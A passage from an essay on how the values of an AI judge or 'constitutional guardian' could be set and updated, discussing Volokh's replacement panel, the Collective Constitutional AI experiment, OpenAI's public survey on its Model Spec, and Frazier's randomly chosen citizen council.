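Training successors on new data under a fixed specification would teach the guardian about new technology and recent rulings without anyone choosing new values for it. Its outlook might not follow the public's, though, because pretraining text seems to shape a model's politics less than later feedback does. Much of the new legal text would also be the guardian's own opinions, or commentary by lawyers who had to accept them. Any shift in its outlook might be mostly accidental, and an accidental shift would not make the court more democratic.

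If each government wrote the specification, the lag would almost disappear, but so would much of the reason for having a guardian. Eric Posner has objected that judges who merely repeat the winning party's views are superfluous, and his objection would apply in full to a guardian that the government could rewrite after every election. The guardian might still restrain local officials who defied national policy, but not the government that controlled it.

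Averaging can be done over time or over people, and Volokh's plan does it over time. He would replace AI judges every three years to take advantage of better technology. A panel of human evaluators would choose each replacement by comparing the candidates' opinions and picking the most persuasive. The evaluators would serve staggered 18-year terms, so they would provide the stability even when the judges were quite new.

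If the panel had nine members, with a new one every two years, a lasting coalition would need at most ten years to appoint a majority and up to three more before the guardian was next replaced. That is similar to the lag with a = 1/9, but doesn't require measuring a. Once the coalition had five evaluators, however, it could change the whole guardian at the next replacement. Volokh's plan would therefore need a further safeguard against sudden capture, such as requiring seven votes out of nine for a new model.

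### Experiments with public input

Averaging over people means asking the public what the specification should contain. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe is the first language model trained this way. Researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants suggested rules for a chatbot on Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant material.

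The researchers chose statements by their support in two groups rather than by a simple majority. Software sorted participants who tended to vote alike into the groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 72% of participants would support it, but its score would be only 0.29, well below the eventual cutoff of about 0.72. This method protects the smaller group, but it also removes most statements on which the groups disagree.

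The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical model on the one Anthropic had written for its Claude models. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behavior to encourage than bad behavior to avoid. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics.

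The political results are more relevant to a guardian. Huang and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of Americans from very liberal to very conservative, and found no measurable difference in which groups each model resembled most. The public's model was slightly less like every group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Half the ideas in the specification had changed, yet the model's measured politics had hardly moved, which is another reason to doubt that developers could control how much a guardian changes by editing a fixed share of the text. But the participants were writing rules for a polite and useful chatbot, and nobody had asked them to change its politics.

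The process also gave the researchers a lot of influence. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They set the cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, and they reworded the winning statements as instructions to a model. These choices were reasonable, and the researchers were open about them, but people who wanted a particular result could use the same choices to get it. In the poll on religious charter schools, the majority changed with the order of the arguments, which shows that a small choice can change the result on a closely divided question.

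A year later, according to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed over 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave and compared their answers with its existing Model Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't. The company still decided which changes to make. In the formula, the public supplied some of the selectors' outlook, while OpenAI kept control of *a* and the timetable.

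Frazier's proposal would make public input regular and give it some force. After three months of briefings, a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models. Developers, research groups and members of the public with at least 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. Companies could ignore the selected constitutions, but would have to train their models on one of them to qualify for federal contracts. The next council could keep, amend or replace all three.

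Random selection would make the council hard for a party to pack. But two-year terms would not average public opinion over time, so a council chosen during a panic could change everything at once. The government could also influence the council, because the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would probably help prepare the briefings and would assess every submission. Frazier designed the council for AI that the government buys, and a version for a constitutional guardian would need overlapping terms or some other way to slow change.

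A more basic problem is that public input is hard to use on subjects that divide people. Huang and colleagues found that their participants mostly agreed with one another, and OpenAI found that its participants mostly agreed with the company. People tend to agree that a chatbot should be honest and easy to understand, but they disagree about abortion and guns. A method that kept only widely shared statements would leave those subjects out of the specification, and the guardian would decide them with whatever values it had picked up in training. If the method kept the majority's view instead, the majority would be instructing a guardian that is meant to protect minority rights.

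Volokh suggests that an all-human Highest Constitutional Council could review an AI supreme court's rulings on subjects such as abortion and guns. Its members might be chosen more for their wisdom and moral judgment than for legal skill. He thinks the AI chief justice would still do about 90% of the job. But the council would have the final say on the most disputed rights, so doctrine on those rights would again depend on who appoints its members and how often seats become vacant.
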